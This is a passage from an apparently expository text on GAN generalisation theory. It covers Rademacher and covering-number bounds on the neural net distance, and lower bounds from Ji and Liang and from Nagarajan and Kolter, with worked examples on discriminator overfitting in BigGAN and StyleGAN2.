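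The theorem's constant is larger than necessary. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so replacing one image moves an average by at most √2/m, half of what the theorem allows for. Using this smaller constant and treating the two directions of error separately, at 97.5 percent confidence each, lowers the bound from 0.056 to 0.042. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the data, which is remarkable given how badly the Wasserstein distance behaves in high dimensions. The tradeoff is that a small single-neuron distance gives only a weak guarantee in high dimensions.

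**The unit ball of a kernel space.** A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two points, for example one that decays with their distance. Weighted sums of the functions k(x_i, ·) make up a space in which each function has a norm, and F contains the functions of norm at most 1. The distance d_F is then the maximum mean discrepancy. The same calculation works here with k(x_i, ·) in place of the vector [x_i; 1]. If k(x, x) never exceeds C_k, the complexity is at most √(C_k/m), and the excess error is at most

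2(2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))√C_k / √m + ε.

For a Gaussian kernel, C_k is 1, and 50,000 images give a bound of 0.040 on functions of size at most 1, again 4 percent. The bound requires a fixed kernel. Many GANs of this type train a network whose outputs feed the kernel, so their function class is a union of many such balls.

**A parametric network.** Let the discriminator have p parameters, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that moving the parameters by a distance t changes any score by at most Lt. Zhang and colleagues cover the box of parameters with small balls, on finer and finer scales, and add up the contributions of all the scales. The excess error is then at most

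(16√(2π) pL + 2Δ√(2 ln(1/δ))) / √m + ε.

The rate is still 1/√m, but the constant grows with the number of parameters p. With L = Δ = 1 and m = 50,000, the bound is 0.20 for one parameter and 1.8 for ten, and from twelve on it exceeds 2, the largest possible distance. This growth is partly an artefact of the proof. The diagonal of a p-dimensional box is proportional to √p, so the coarsest scales in the sum allow for score differences far larger than Δ, which do not exist.

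### Counting networks

Before Zhang and colleagues brought in Rademacher complexity, Arora and colleagues used the more elementary argument that a network with p parameters cannot compute very many noticeably different functions. They assume that the parameters lie in the unit ball, and they allow a concave function φ of the scores, with values between −Δ and Δ and slope at most L_φ.

Some finite set of parameter settings is dense enough that every possible setting lies within ε/(8LL_φ) of one in the set, and the logarithm of its size is of order p log(LL_φp/ε). Each discriminator in the set is a fixed function, so its sample average lies within ε/4 of its true average except with a probability that falls exponentially in m. Adding these probabilities over the set shows that, if m is large enough, all the sample averages are this accurate at once with high probability. Any other discriminator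 has a neighbour in the set, and moving to that neighbour changes the true average and the sample average by at most ε/8 each. The total error is therefore at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2 on the real side, and the same bound holds on the generated side.

The result is their Theorem 3.1. For a universal constant c, if

m ≥ c p Δ² log(LL_φp/ε) / ε²

and each side has at least m samples, the gap between the true distance and the sample distance is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p).

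So the required number of samples grows like p log p, compared with p² in the parametric bound of Zhang and colleagues. It also now grows only logarithmically with the Lipschitz constant L, which can be exponential in the number of layers. Even so, with c, Δ, L and L_φ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, 50,000 samples are enough for only about 75 parameters, and the proof requires a c well above 1, which lowers that number further.

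The logarithmic loss also needs an adjustment, because log t falls without limit as t approaches 0, so no finite Δ exists. Arora and colleagues point out that training often already uses log(δ' + (1 − δ')t) for a small δ', which never drops below log δ'. With δ' = 0.01, Δ is 4.6, and the theorem's Δ² factor multiplies the required sample size by 21.

### Weight norms instead of parameter counts

The bound from a covering argument grows with every parameter, even one that hardly affects the output. The bound for the ReLU unit grew only with the length of v and of the data. Extending that calculation to deep networks gives bounds that do not contain p.

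Zhang and colleagues borrow one such bound from work on classifiers. Its main factor is the product of the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices. Spectral normalisation sets each of these values to about 1, so they suggest that the bound may help to explain why the method works. A second factor measures how far each matrix lies from a fixed reference matrix, and it can grow with the width of the network even after normalisation.

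Ji and Liang use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Let A be the product of the largest norms allowed in each layer, let r be the largest length of a data point, and let the discriminator be a ReLU network with ℓ layers. With m real and n generated samples, the gap between the two distances is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√2 · rA · (2√(ℓ ln 2) + √ln(1/δ) + √2) · (1/√m + 1/√n).

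With eight layers, rA = 1 and 50,000 samples on each side, this is 0.099 for scores of size at most 1, regardless of layer width. But A = 1 is a severe constraint on the product of the eight layers' Frobenius norms, since a single 512 by 512 weight matrix whose singular values all equal 1 has a Frobenius norm of 22.6.

Could a cleverer estimate of the distance do better than plugging in the two samples? Ji and Liang proved that it could not do much better. For any method of estimating d_F from the samples, there are distributions with bounded support for which the error is at least

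0.17 · rA · max(1/√m, 1/√n)

with probability at least ¼. The proof constructs two situations with different true distances whose samples look almost alike, so that any method must go wrong in one of them. A coin shows the principle. The share of heads in 50,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.0022, so no analysis of the tosses can reliably tell a coin with a probability of 0.500 from one with 0.502.

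The upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the sample size, the weight norms and the magnitude of the data. They differ by a factor of √ℓ, which Ji and Liang left as an open problem, and by constants that are not small. In the eight-layer example, the lower bound is 0.00076, about 130 times smaller than the upper bound. Together, the bounds show that halving the worst-case error for a fixed class takes four times as many samples.

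### When the noise is finite too

The bounds on the excess error so far assume unlimited noise. Ji, Zhou and Liang (2021), in *Understanding Estimation and Generalization Error of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied training that reuses N fixed noise vectors. This setting fits GANs that translate images from one collection into another, because the generator's input is a limited set of photographs.

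Write F∘G for the class of all functions f(G(z)), which combine a discriminator with a generator. In terms of Rademacher complexity, their Theorem 1 bounds the excess error by

4R_m(F) + 4R_N(F∘G)

plus confidence terms. For ReLU networks the two together form one deeper network, and the second term becomes

4 A_D A_G r_z √(3(s + ℓ − 1)) / √N,

where A_D and A_G are the products of weight norms in the discriminator and the generator, r_z is the largest length of a noise vector, and s and ℓ are the numbers of layers in the generator and the discriminator. The matching term for the real data is 4A_D r_x √(3ℓ)/√m, with r_x the largest length of a real data point. Generator capacity therefore enters through A_G and s, and only in the term that shrinks with N.

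Suppose both networks have eight layers and A_G r_z is ten times r_x. The two terms are then equal when N is about 188 times m, or 9.4 million noise vectors for 50,000 images. With fresh noise at every step, the noise term vanishes and the bound no longer depends on the generator's capacity.

Ji and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10, drawing the noise from a fixed pool. They subtracted the trained discriminator's score difference on the training samples from its score difference on 2,000 test samples.

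| Noise vectors in the pool | Test minus training score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 |
| 500 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 50,000 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 |
| Unlimited | 0.031 |

The gap shrinks as the number of noise vectors grows, as the theory predicts, but more slowly. Going from 100 to 50,000 vectors should shrink the noise term 22-fold, but the excess over the unlimited case fell only from 0.027 to 0.010. A worst-case bound need not describe a typical run, and the table has no error bars. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, then 2,000 samples on each side have a sampling error of up to 0.016, which is larger than most of the steps between neighbouring rows. The finding that a pool of 100,000 vectors gave image scores very close to those with unlimited noise is easier to trust.

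The same paper also gives a lower bound for learning a distribution, as opposed to measuring a distance. For any method of building a distribution from m real samples, there is a true distribution for which the neural net distance between the two is at least 0.015 r_x A_D/√m, with probability above 0.42. No training method, adversarial or otherwise, can therefore beat the 1/√m rate for every true distribution.

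Ji and colleagues also use stability to bound the gap of the discriminator that stochastic gradient training returns, without a supremum over the class. If replacing a single training example hardly changes the trained networks, the score on that example cannot depend much on whether it was in the training set. The resulting bound on the expected gap falls like 1/m + 1/N and grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

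The theorem holds only if the step size shrinks like c/(t log t) at step t, for a small constant c. Over 500,000 steps, these step sizes add up to only about 3.4c, so the networks barely leave their starting point, much as if training had stopped early. The step sizes in practical GAN training add up to far more, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

The 1/√m rate cannot improve in the worst case, so newer work has changed either the training procedure or the quantity under study. The 2025 paper on learned transport maps by Tarasov and colleagues changes the quantity.

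Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, also use d_F but start from a trained model, which may be a diffusion model. They train a discriminator to separate the model's output from the data, then use its scores to reweight the model's distribution. With the logarithmic loss, the weight is D(x)/(1 − D(x)). In the earlier example, the generator produced a cat 80 percent of the time and a dog 20 percent, while the data were half and half. With the best discriminator, the weights are 0.625 for the cat and 2.5 for the dog. The reweighted probabilities, 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5, are both 0.5, which matches the data exactly.

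Call the starting model Q and the refined one Q*. With the factor of 2 from the ghost-sample argument, their Theorem 2 becomes

d_F(P_r, Q*) ≤ (discrepancy between P̂_r and Q) − (divergence of Q* from Q) + 2R_m(F) + Δ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

The discrepancy is the best value of the discriminator's training objective, shifted so that a perfect model scores 0. In the example of the cat and the dog, the discrepancy and the divergence between the refined and the original model are both 0.101, so subtracting one from the other leaves 0. This subtraction is the new element. A richer class F can remove more of the original model's error, but it also has a higher complexity, and Husain and colleagues conclude that developers should regularise these discriminators instead of making them as expressive as possible. The original model may have trained on the same data, again because the supremum that produces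 the complexity term runs over F alone.

The theorem assumes that F is convex and contains f + b for every f in F and every constant b. The set of functions a fixed network architecture can represent is usually not convex, because the average of two networks is generally a larger network. Allowing arbitrary constants also makes both R_m and Δ infinite if we take the formula literally. We can fix this by removing the constant before measuring the complexity, since it cancels from any difference of averages.

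The coefficient of the complexity term matters more. Husain and colleagues define the complexity with a factor of 1/m but give it a coefficient of 1 in their bound, and the million-point example shows that 1 is too small. If the starting model is the memorising generator and F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, plus constants, then refinement changes nothing and the first two terms are zero. The true distance is 0.999, but R_m and the confidence term add up to only about 0.54, so the bound fails. With a coefficient of 2, the bound is about 1.04, which is correct but vacuous because the distance cannot exceed 1.

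The guarantee also concerns the ideal refined distribution. Husain and colleagues note that adding the discriminator's correction at each noise level of a diffusion model does not by itself produce samples from Q*. They leave experiments with new losses to later work.

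## When the Rademacher bound fails

The bound 4R_m(F) on the excess error helps only when the Rademacher complexity R_m(F) is small. A large complexity always points to a large uniform gap, because the ghost-sample argument has a converse. If every score lies between −Δ and Δ, then

E[U_r] ≥ ½R_m(F) − Δ/(2√m).

A class that fits random signs well therefore contains discriminators whose training averages are far from their true averages. But the bound can be large even when this gap is small for the discriminator that training produces. Nobody can compute R_m exactly for a large network, so theorists replace it with formulas based on the number or size of the weights, which may give values far above R_m. U_r also describes the worst discriminator in F, which training may never produce.

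### Classes that fit any sample

If the real data come from a continuous distribution, no two of the m samples coincide, so the class of all 0/1 functions can match any pattern of signs on them. Its complexity is therefore ½ at every sample size, and the gap never shrinks, whereas in the million-point example it eventually does. For any m, the function that equals 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere has a training average of 1 and a true average of 0.

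Continuous functions with values between −1 and 1 can also match any signs on distinct points. Zhang and colleagues use this class for the total variation distance. Its Rademacher complexity R_m is 1, so the bound 4R_m equals 4, which is vacuous because no distance defined by this class exceeds 2. No bound below 2 can hold for every distribution, because a continuous uniform distribution is at distance 2 from its own sample.

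Zhang and colleagues add that training with such a strong distance can still give a good result under a weaker one. Suppose a generator comes within 0.01 of the training set in total variation. Networks with scores between −1 and 1 belong to the larger class, so the generator is also within 0.01 of the training set in neural net distance. Its neural net distance to the real distribution is then at most 0.01 + U_r, where U_r is the uniform gap of the networks alone.

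### Gaussian samples in high dimensions

Lemma 1 of Arora and colleagues covers the two distances that GAN papers name most often, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) and the Wasserstein distance (W). Let P be a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, and let P̂ be the empirical distribution of m samples from it. Then JS(P, P̂) = log 2, the maximum, for every m, and W(P, P̂) ≥ 1.1 unless m is exponentially large in d.

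The Jensen-Shannon half of the result holds in any dimension, even for a Gaussian on a line. P̂ puts all its weight on m points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so the two do not overlap.

The Wasserstein half of the lemma depends on how far apart the samples lie. With variance 1/d in each coordinate, a sample has length close to 1. Two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras they lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. For d = 3,072, the dimension of a 32 by 32 colour image, this distance has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Even the nearest of 50,000 samples is typically about 1.35 from a new sample. Any transport plan from P̂ to P must therefore move almost all of the mass more than 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance exceeds the lemma's bound of 1.1.

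For comparison, a single point at the origin has a Wasserstein distance of about 1 from the same Gaussian. By this measure, a generator that always outputs the average image scores better than one that reproduces 50,000 real samples.

Arora and colleagues also compare two independent samples from the same Gaussian, as if the generator were perfect. The true distances are zero, but between the samples the Jensen-Shannon divergence is again log 2 and the Wasserstein distance is again at least 1.1. They prove that blurring every sample with Gaussian noise, which makes both distributions continuous, leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence within 1/m of log 2 if the typical length of the noise is below c/√(ln m), for some small constant c. Here the spacing between samples does matter, because the noise around each sample is too narrow to overlap much with its neighbors'.

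### The rate for Lipschitz functions

More data lowers the Wasserstein distance, but very slowly. In *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, Yang and E (2021) cite the result that W(P_r, P̂_r) is of order m^(−1/d) for the uniform distribution on a d-dimensional unit cube. The exponent is −1/d because it takes about (1/r)^d samples to have one within distance r of every point in the cube, so m samples leave typical distances of order m^(−1/d).

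For d = 3,072, the factor m^(−1/d) is 1 for a single image and 0.9965 for 50,000 images. Halving the distance takes 2^3072 times as much data, a number with 925 digits. Zhang and colleagues derive the same exponent for the Rademacher complexity of bounded Lipschitz functions when d is above 2, and show that it is essentially the best possible.

A better learning method does not avoid the problem either. Yang and E quote a lower bound that applies to every method that estimates a distribution from m samples. For some distribution on the cube, the method's average squared error is at least of order m^(−2/d), measured in W_2, a version of W based on squared distances. This is a worst case, and photographs do not fill the cube. If they lay on a smooth surface of 20 dimensions, the distance would shrink as m^(−1/20), and halving it would take about a million times as many images.

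### Penalties that leave the loss infinite

Yang and E asked what the gradient penalty and similar penalties achieve when the discriminator may be any smooth function f. The training loss is then

sup over f of E_{x∼P̂_r}[f(x)] − E_{x∼P_g}[f(x)] − cR(f).

They consider four forms of R(f), all averaged over the whole cube: the squared score, the squared slope, the squared difference between the slope and 1, and a penalty only on slopes above 1. They state in Proposition 5 that in three or more dimensions the loss is infinite for every generated distribution other than the training set, however large the constant c.

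The bound fails because a tall, thin spike in the discriminator's score at a training point adds almost nothing to the squared-slope penalty. A spike of height h and width r has a slope of about h/r, but only inside a region of volume about r^d, so it adds about h²r^(d−2) to the penalty. In three dimensions, a spike 1,000 high and 10^(−8) wide adds about 0.01. Spikes like this on all the training points raise the average real score by 1,000, while generated samples almost never land on one. Making a spike narrower reduces its penalty further, so the penalty doesn't limit its height.

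The proposition does not cover the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, because they measure the slope along lines that each end at a training point, where the spike would be. If a line has length ℓ and average slope s, the scores at its ends differ by at most ℓs, and the penalty is at least λ(s − 1)². The score difference minus the penalty is therefore at most ℓ + ℓ²/(4λ). For the Gaussian samples above, with ℓ = 1.41 and λ = 10, this caps the loss at 1.46. The cap is slightly above the typical distance between two samples, so it does not prevent memorisation.

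A discriminator with an infinite optimum can't be trained to completion, but it can still be trained for a short time. Yang and E also analysed a simplified GAN that replaces the generator with a freely adjustable density. Its discriminator is a kernel function with a penalty on its squared score, and it learns at the same speed as the density. If training stops after a time of order m^(1/4), the W_2 error is at most of order m^(−1/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, as long as the starting density is close enough to the target in the kernel's norm. Halving this bound takes 256 times the data instead of 2^3072 times. If training continues, the density converges to the training set.

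Their Proposition 9 suggests why stopping early works. The time a discriminator of this kind needs to approach the best 1-Lipschitz function for the sample grows at least like m^(1−2/d), which is almost proportional to m in high dimensions. Large classes can therefore contain harmful discriminators that training takes a long time to reach.

### A million parameters and 50,000 images

Suppose a discriminator has a million parameters, is trained on 50,000 images and gives scores between −1 and 1. Suppose also, generously, that moving the parameters by a distance t changes no score by more than t.

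The complexity term in Zhang and colleagues' parametric bound then comes to about 180,000, but the largest possible distance is 2. The bound would drop below 2 only with about 400 trillion images.

The counting argument of Arora and colleagues gives a better bound, but it is still too loose to be useful. Even with an optimistic c = 1, their Theorem 3.1 requires 1.6 billion samples to guarantee an error of 0.1, and with 50,000 samples it guarantees only an error of about 15. When discriminator scores lie between 0 and 1, the distance can never exceed 1, yet the theorem requires 14 million samples to guarantee an error of 1.

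A bound of 180,000 holds whether the gap is 0.001 or 2, so it cannot be used to estimate the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes the same problem for classifiers that fit their training data exactly, where a uniform bound may be valid but numerically loose.

### Random labels

We can test directly whether a large network's complexity is really large by checking whether it can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who proved the GAN bounds) did this with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced all 50,000 training labels with random ones from the ten classes and left the optimiser and its settings unchanged.

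| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

None of these runs used weight decay or random cropping. The networks learned the meaningless labels almost perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such a class, for outputs of ±1, is about 1, the largest possible value. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + d parameters can fit any labels on m points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, that is 103,072 parameters, a tenth the size of the network above.

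By the converse inequality, the average uniform gap of such a class is at least about ½. The bound is therefore large because U_r itself is large, not because the formula is loose. But the trained network need not have the largest gap in the class. The Inception network fitted the true labels perfectly and still classified 85.8 percent of the test images correctly, a gap of about 14 points. When the same architecture was trained in the same way on the same images with random labels, the gap was 90 points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of images has the same value in both cases.

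### Norms, and the case against uniform convergence

One answer is to measure the size of the trained weights instead of counting them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) wrote in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that any analysis based only on the number of possible labellings is "doomed" once a network can fit them all. Zhang and colleagues used Bartlett and colleagues' singular-value bound for GANs. For classifiers, the bound also divides by the margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest.

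Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of singular values closely tracked the difference between test and training error. After they divided the margins by the network's complexity, random labels gave visibly smaller margins than true ones, so the normalized margins do detect the harder problem. However, the researchers compared whole distributions of these margins and did not use them to compute a single guaranteed error.

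The guaranteed errors remain far too large. Suppose a discriminator has eight 512 by 512 weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1, as spectral normalisation permits, and its input images have length 1. The version that Zhang and colleagues state for discriminators, with zero matrices as the reference, starts to apply at about 16 billion images and is still vacuous at that number. Ji and Liang's bound, which uses Frobenius norms, is worse. It was 0.099 when the product of the eight norms was 1, but here the product is 6.9 × 10^10, which raises the bound to 6.8 billion. Yet the network's scores for two images never differ by more than the distance between the images.

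Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can even increase as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one image at a time, until 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), while the norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further with more data to fit. With sixteen times as many images, the test error would fall to about a third and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

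They blamed the method behind the bounds, uniform convergence, which limits the generalization gap of every function in a class at once. Their Theorem 3.1 gives an example where even the tightest uniform convergence bound fails, although that bound covers only the classifiers that training would return. Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part is 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of squared length 1/m. The long part is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. The weights of a linear classifier start at zero, and training adds each input multiplied by its label of ±1.

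On a fresh input, the short part contributes 4 in the direction of the correct class. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D), which is 1 when D is 1,024 times m. The classifier is then wrong on about 3 fresh inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the noise matches itself and adds 32, so the total is about 36 and the training error is zero.

Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the short parts and labels, turns the match into a mismatch. The total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. The reversed training set is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. It therefore has to hold for some classifier on the reversed version of its own training set. The classifier's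 error is 1 on that set and ε on test data, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew, but the network misclassified every point of a set they made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training data that hardly affect fresh inputs.

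The theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training average may lie from the true average in either direction. GAN discriminators are also usually trained with explicit regularisation, such as a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, and the theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence works in that case.

No accepted replacement has appeared. For classifiers, newer accounts explain good test results by the training algorithm's preference for simple solutions, such as those with small norms. Classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a function class to a small generalisation gap. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no such theorem links the simplicity of an individual solution to generalisation, so the newer accounts rely on an assumption that nobody has justified.

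### What one measured discriminator proves

In some cases no better theory could produce a small bound. The discriminator of a large image GAN from 2018 classified over 98 percent of its training images as real, but only 50 to 55 percent of real images it had not seen. Let f(x) be 1 when this discriminator labels x as real and 0 otherwise. Its training average is at least 0.98 and its true average is about 0.55 or less, so

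U_r ≥ 0.98 − 0.55 = 0.43.

A single discriminator is enough for this conclusion because U_r is a supremum over the class. With 10,000 unseen images, the sampling error in the second figure has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

The result is also very unlikely to be due to the particular training set. By McDiarmid's inequality, with 50,000 images U_r exceeds its average by more than 0.012 in fewer than one training set in a million. Unless the developers drew an extremely unusual training set, the average uniform gap at that sample size is therefore above 0.4, and every correct uniform bound must be too. The term 2U_r in the bound on the excess error is at least 0.86, while the excess error itself can be at most 1.

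Shrinking the class to the discriminators that training returns does not help, because this discriminator is among them and its own gap is 0.43. A one-sided bound does not help either, because the training average is the higher of the two. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, by contrast, the trained classifier did well on fresh inputs and only the uniform bound was large.

The inference concerns yes-or-no decisions, and the gap in the raw scores may be much smaller. If the discriminator gave 0.51 to every image it accepted and 0.49 to every image it rejected, the average scores would differ by only 0.009 at the same accuracies. A bound on the Wasserstein or logarithmic loss could then still be small, and checking this would require the raw scores on training and held-out images.

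## Overfitting in the discriminator

A gap of 0.43 between training images and unseen ones shows that a discriminator has fitted its training set closely, but not that it has overfitted. Adlam and colleagues say that a discriminator f overfits when its score on the training samples, L_f(P̂_r, P̂_g), rises at the expense of its score on the true distributions, L_f(P_r, P_g). A single measurement cannot show this change. In practice, the score on held-out real images and fresh generated ones stands in for the true score.

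### Compared with what?

A score can rise or fall only relative to some other score. The most natural comparison is with an earlier stage of the same training run. Suppose someone freezes a generator, trains a discriminator against it and gets these invented scores:

| Training steps | Training score | Held-out score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
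| 30,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Between 10,000 and 20,000 steps, the difference between training and held-out scores grows tenfold, but the discriminator also gets better at recognising unseen images, so it does not overfit. Between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, it gets worse at recognising them, so it does overfit. It is still slightly better on unseen images at step 30,000 than at step 10,000, so comparing only those two steps would miss the overfitting. Overfitting should therefore be measured against the best held-out score so far, which is also where early stopping would end the run.

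In a real GAN the generator changes too. If it improves, its images become harder to tell from real ones, and both scores fall even for an excellent discriminator. The difference between the scores is less affected. Images generated from fresh noise contribute the same average to both scores, so they cancel out and leave the discriminator's average on training images minus its average on held-out real images. To compare held-out scores across training steps, an experimenter has to save discriminators from several steps and test them all on the same generated images. Even this comparison is imperfect, because each discriminator learned to reject images from the generator at its own step.

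Another comparison is between discriminators of different capacity trained on the same images. The wider one overfits relative to the narrower one if its training score is higher and its held-out score is lower. A third comparison is between two copies of one architecture, one trained on 50,000 images and the other on 5,000. The smaller set is easier to memorise, so almost any large network will overfit by this comparison if the set shrinks enough. Adlam and colleagues name both causes of overfitting, a class F that is too complex and a training set that is too small.

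Adlam and colleagues' definition fails to capture overfitting when the generator is perfect. Every discriminator then has a true score of exactly 0, so the score cannot fall. The memorising discriminator in the million-point example would not count as overfitting, even though it would push the perfect generator towards the training points.

### Conditions that resemble overfitting

A large gap between the training and held-out scores can be stable. If the training score stays at 0.60 and the held-out score at 0.20 for 100,000 steps, the discriminator has a generalisation problem but is not getting worse. Adlam and colleagues applied their definition this way to their own experiment. They found a consistent gap but no overfitting, because the held-out score stayed near zero.

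A discriminator is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a discriminator correctly classifies every training image and about 80 percent of held-out ones, and always gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer it chooses. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer is −0.22 on the training images and −0.50 on the held-out ones. If further training raises 0.8 to 0.99 without changing any decision, the first average improves to −0.01 and the second drops to −0.93. The discriminator has then overfitted as measured by the logarithmic loss, although its accuracy is unchanged.

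A discriminator may also separate real from generated images perfectly without overfitting. If the generator produces static, a good discriminator rejects every generated image and accepts every real photograph, so its score is 1 on both the training and the held-out data. This can harm training, because a confident discriminator may give the generator almost no gradient, but more real training images would not help. Held-out real images are needed to distinguish this case from memorisation.

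### BigGAN's accuracy test

The 0.43 gap is for the discriminator of BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. At 128 by 128 pixels, BigGAN reached an FID of 8.7, compared with 18.65 for the best earlier model. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, then jumped when training collapsed and the images deteriorated within a few hundred steps.

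Brock and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was memorising training images, so they took discriminators from before the collapse and measured what share of real images each one judged to be real. The share was over 98 percent for training images and 50 to 55 percent for validation images, whatever regularisation they had used, which is the source of the 0.43 gap. They concluded that the discriminator was "indeed memorizing the training set".

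The gap is beyond dispute, but the test does not show how it changed during training. If the discriminator accepted 80 percent of validation images halfway through training and 52 percent later, it overfitted by this measure. If it accepted about 52 percent throughout, it memorised its training set without overfitting, because its held-out performance never fell. The published percentages are consistent with both cases.

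BigGAN's discriminator could probably still tell unseen photographs from generated images much better than chance, although Brock and colleagues also describe its 50 to 55 percent accuracy on unseen real images as no better than random guessing. Random guessing would accept half of the generated images as well as half of the real ones. BigGAN used the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − D(x)) for a real image and max(0, 1 + D(G(z))) for a generated one. Every generated image that the discriminator accepts, with a score above zero, therefore has a loss above 1. If the average loss on generated images is 0.1, the discriminator accepts at most 10 percent of them. BigGAN's discriminator had a loss near zero, so it probably accepted very few generated images and about half of the unseen photographs.

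Brock and colleagues also proposed a way that memorisation might destabilise training. Once the discriminator confidently classifies every training image as real, the hinge loss gives no gradient from real images. Only generated images then change the weights, which lowers the scores until many real images fall below the hinge margin and cause a sudden large correction. This would explain the spikes they saw in the discriminator's largest singular values. But the remedies this explanation suggests did not work. Raising the hinge margin up to threefold neither prevented collapse nor reduced the spikes, and a smaller discriminator or dropout (switching off random units during training) made the results worse.

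Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a private Google collection, and those runs stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. On ImageNet, the full model typically collapsed after about 165,000 steps. With two discriminator updates per step and batches of 2,048, the discriminator had by then processed each ImageNet image about 530 times. The same number of updates on the larger set covers each image about twice, which leaves little chance to memorise it. The comparison suggests that dataset size matters, but the two collections also differ in content, and Brock and colleagues did not report validation accuracy for the larger one.

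### When FID turns upward

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN of the time, on random subsets of different sizes. The subsets came from FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. They added mirror images to the largest set, bringing it to 140,000. For each run they drew a new subset and new starting weights. They had also tried BigGAN, but about half of its runs failed to converge.

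"Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data" (Karras et al., 2020) measured FID between 50,000 generated images and all the available real images, even when the GAN had trained on only a few thousand of them. FID is biased upward when the real sample is small, so using only the training images as the real sample would have biased the scores by different amounts for different subset sizes.

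All the runs began alike, but then progress stopped and FID started to rise, earlier for smaller training sets. The discriminator's raw outputs, where a positive number means "real", initially overlapped for real and generated images but then drifted apart. FID began to worsen at about the point where the overlap disappeared. The discriminator's accuracy on a separate validation set fell at the same time, and it scored the validation images more and more like generated ones.

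The fall in validation accuracy is much stronger evidence of overfitting than BigGAN's single measurement. An improving generator could also lower validation accuracy, but it would have lowered the scores of the training images too, and FID would have gone down. Instead, the discriminator grew more confident about the training images while the generated images got worse.

### Measuring overfitting during training

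Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures:

r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated])

r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

D_train, D_validation and D_generated are the discriminator's raw outputs on training, validation and generated images. E is an average over four consecutive batches, or 256 images. In both cases, 0 is meant to indicate no overfitting and 1 complete overfitting.

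Suppose the average output is 2.0 on training images, 0.5 on validation images and −2.0 on generated ones. Then r_v = (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 2.0) = 0.375. If 230 of the 256 training images have positive outputs and the other 26 have negative ones, r_t = (230 − 26)/256, or about 0.80. Karras and colleagues describe r_t as an estimate of the share of training images with positive outputs, but that share is (1 + r_t)/2, or about 90 percent here. BigGAN's discriminator, which judged over 98 percent of training images real, would have an r_t above 0.96.

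r_v is the training score minus the held-out score, divided by the training score, so it is the fraction of the training score that is lost on unseen images. In the example, the training score is 4.0 and the held-out score is 2.5, so r_v is 0.375. When r_v reaches 1, the discriminator gives unseen real images the same average output as generated ones. Multiplying every output by ten changes neither measure, so neither can detect overconfidence that comes only from larger outputs.

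A rising r_v does not always mean overfitting as Adlam and colleagues define it. If the training score grows from 4.0 to 8.0 and the held-out score from 2.5 to 3.0, r_v rises from 0.375 to 0.625, even though the discriminator has got better at recognising unseen images.

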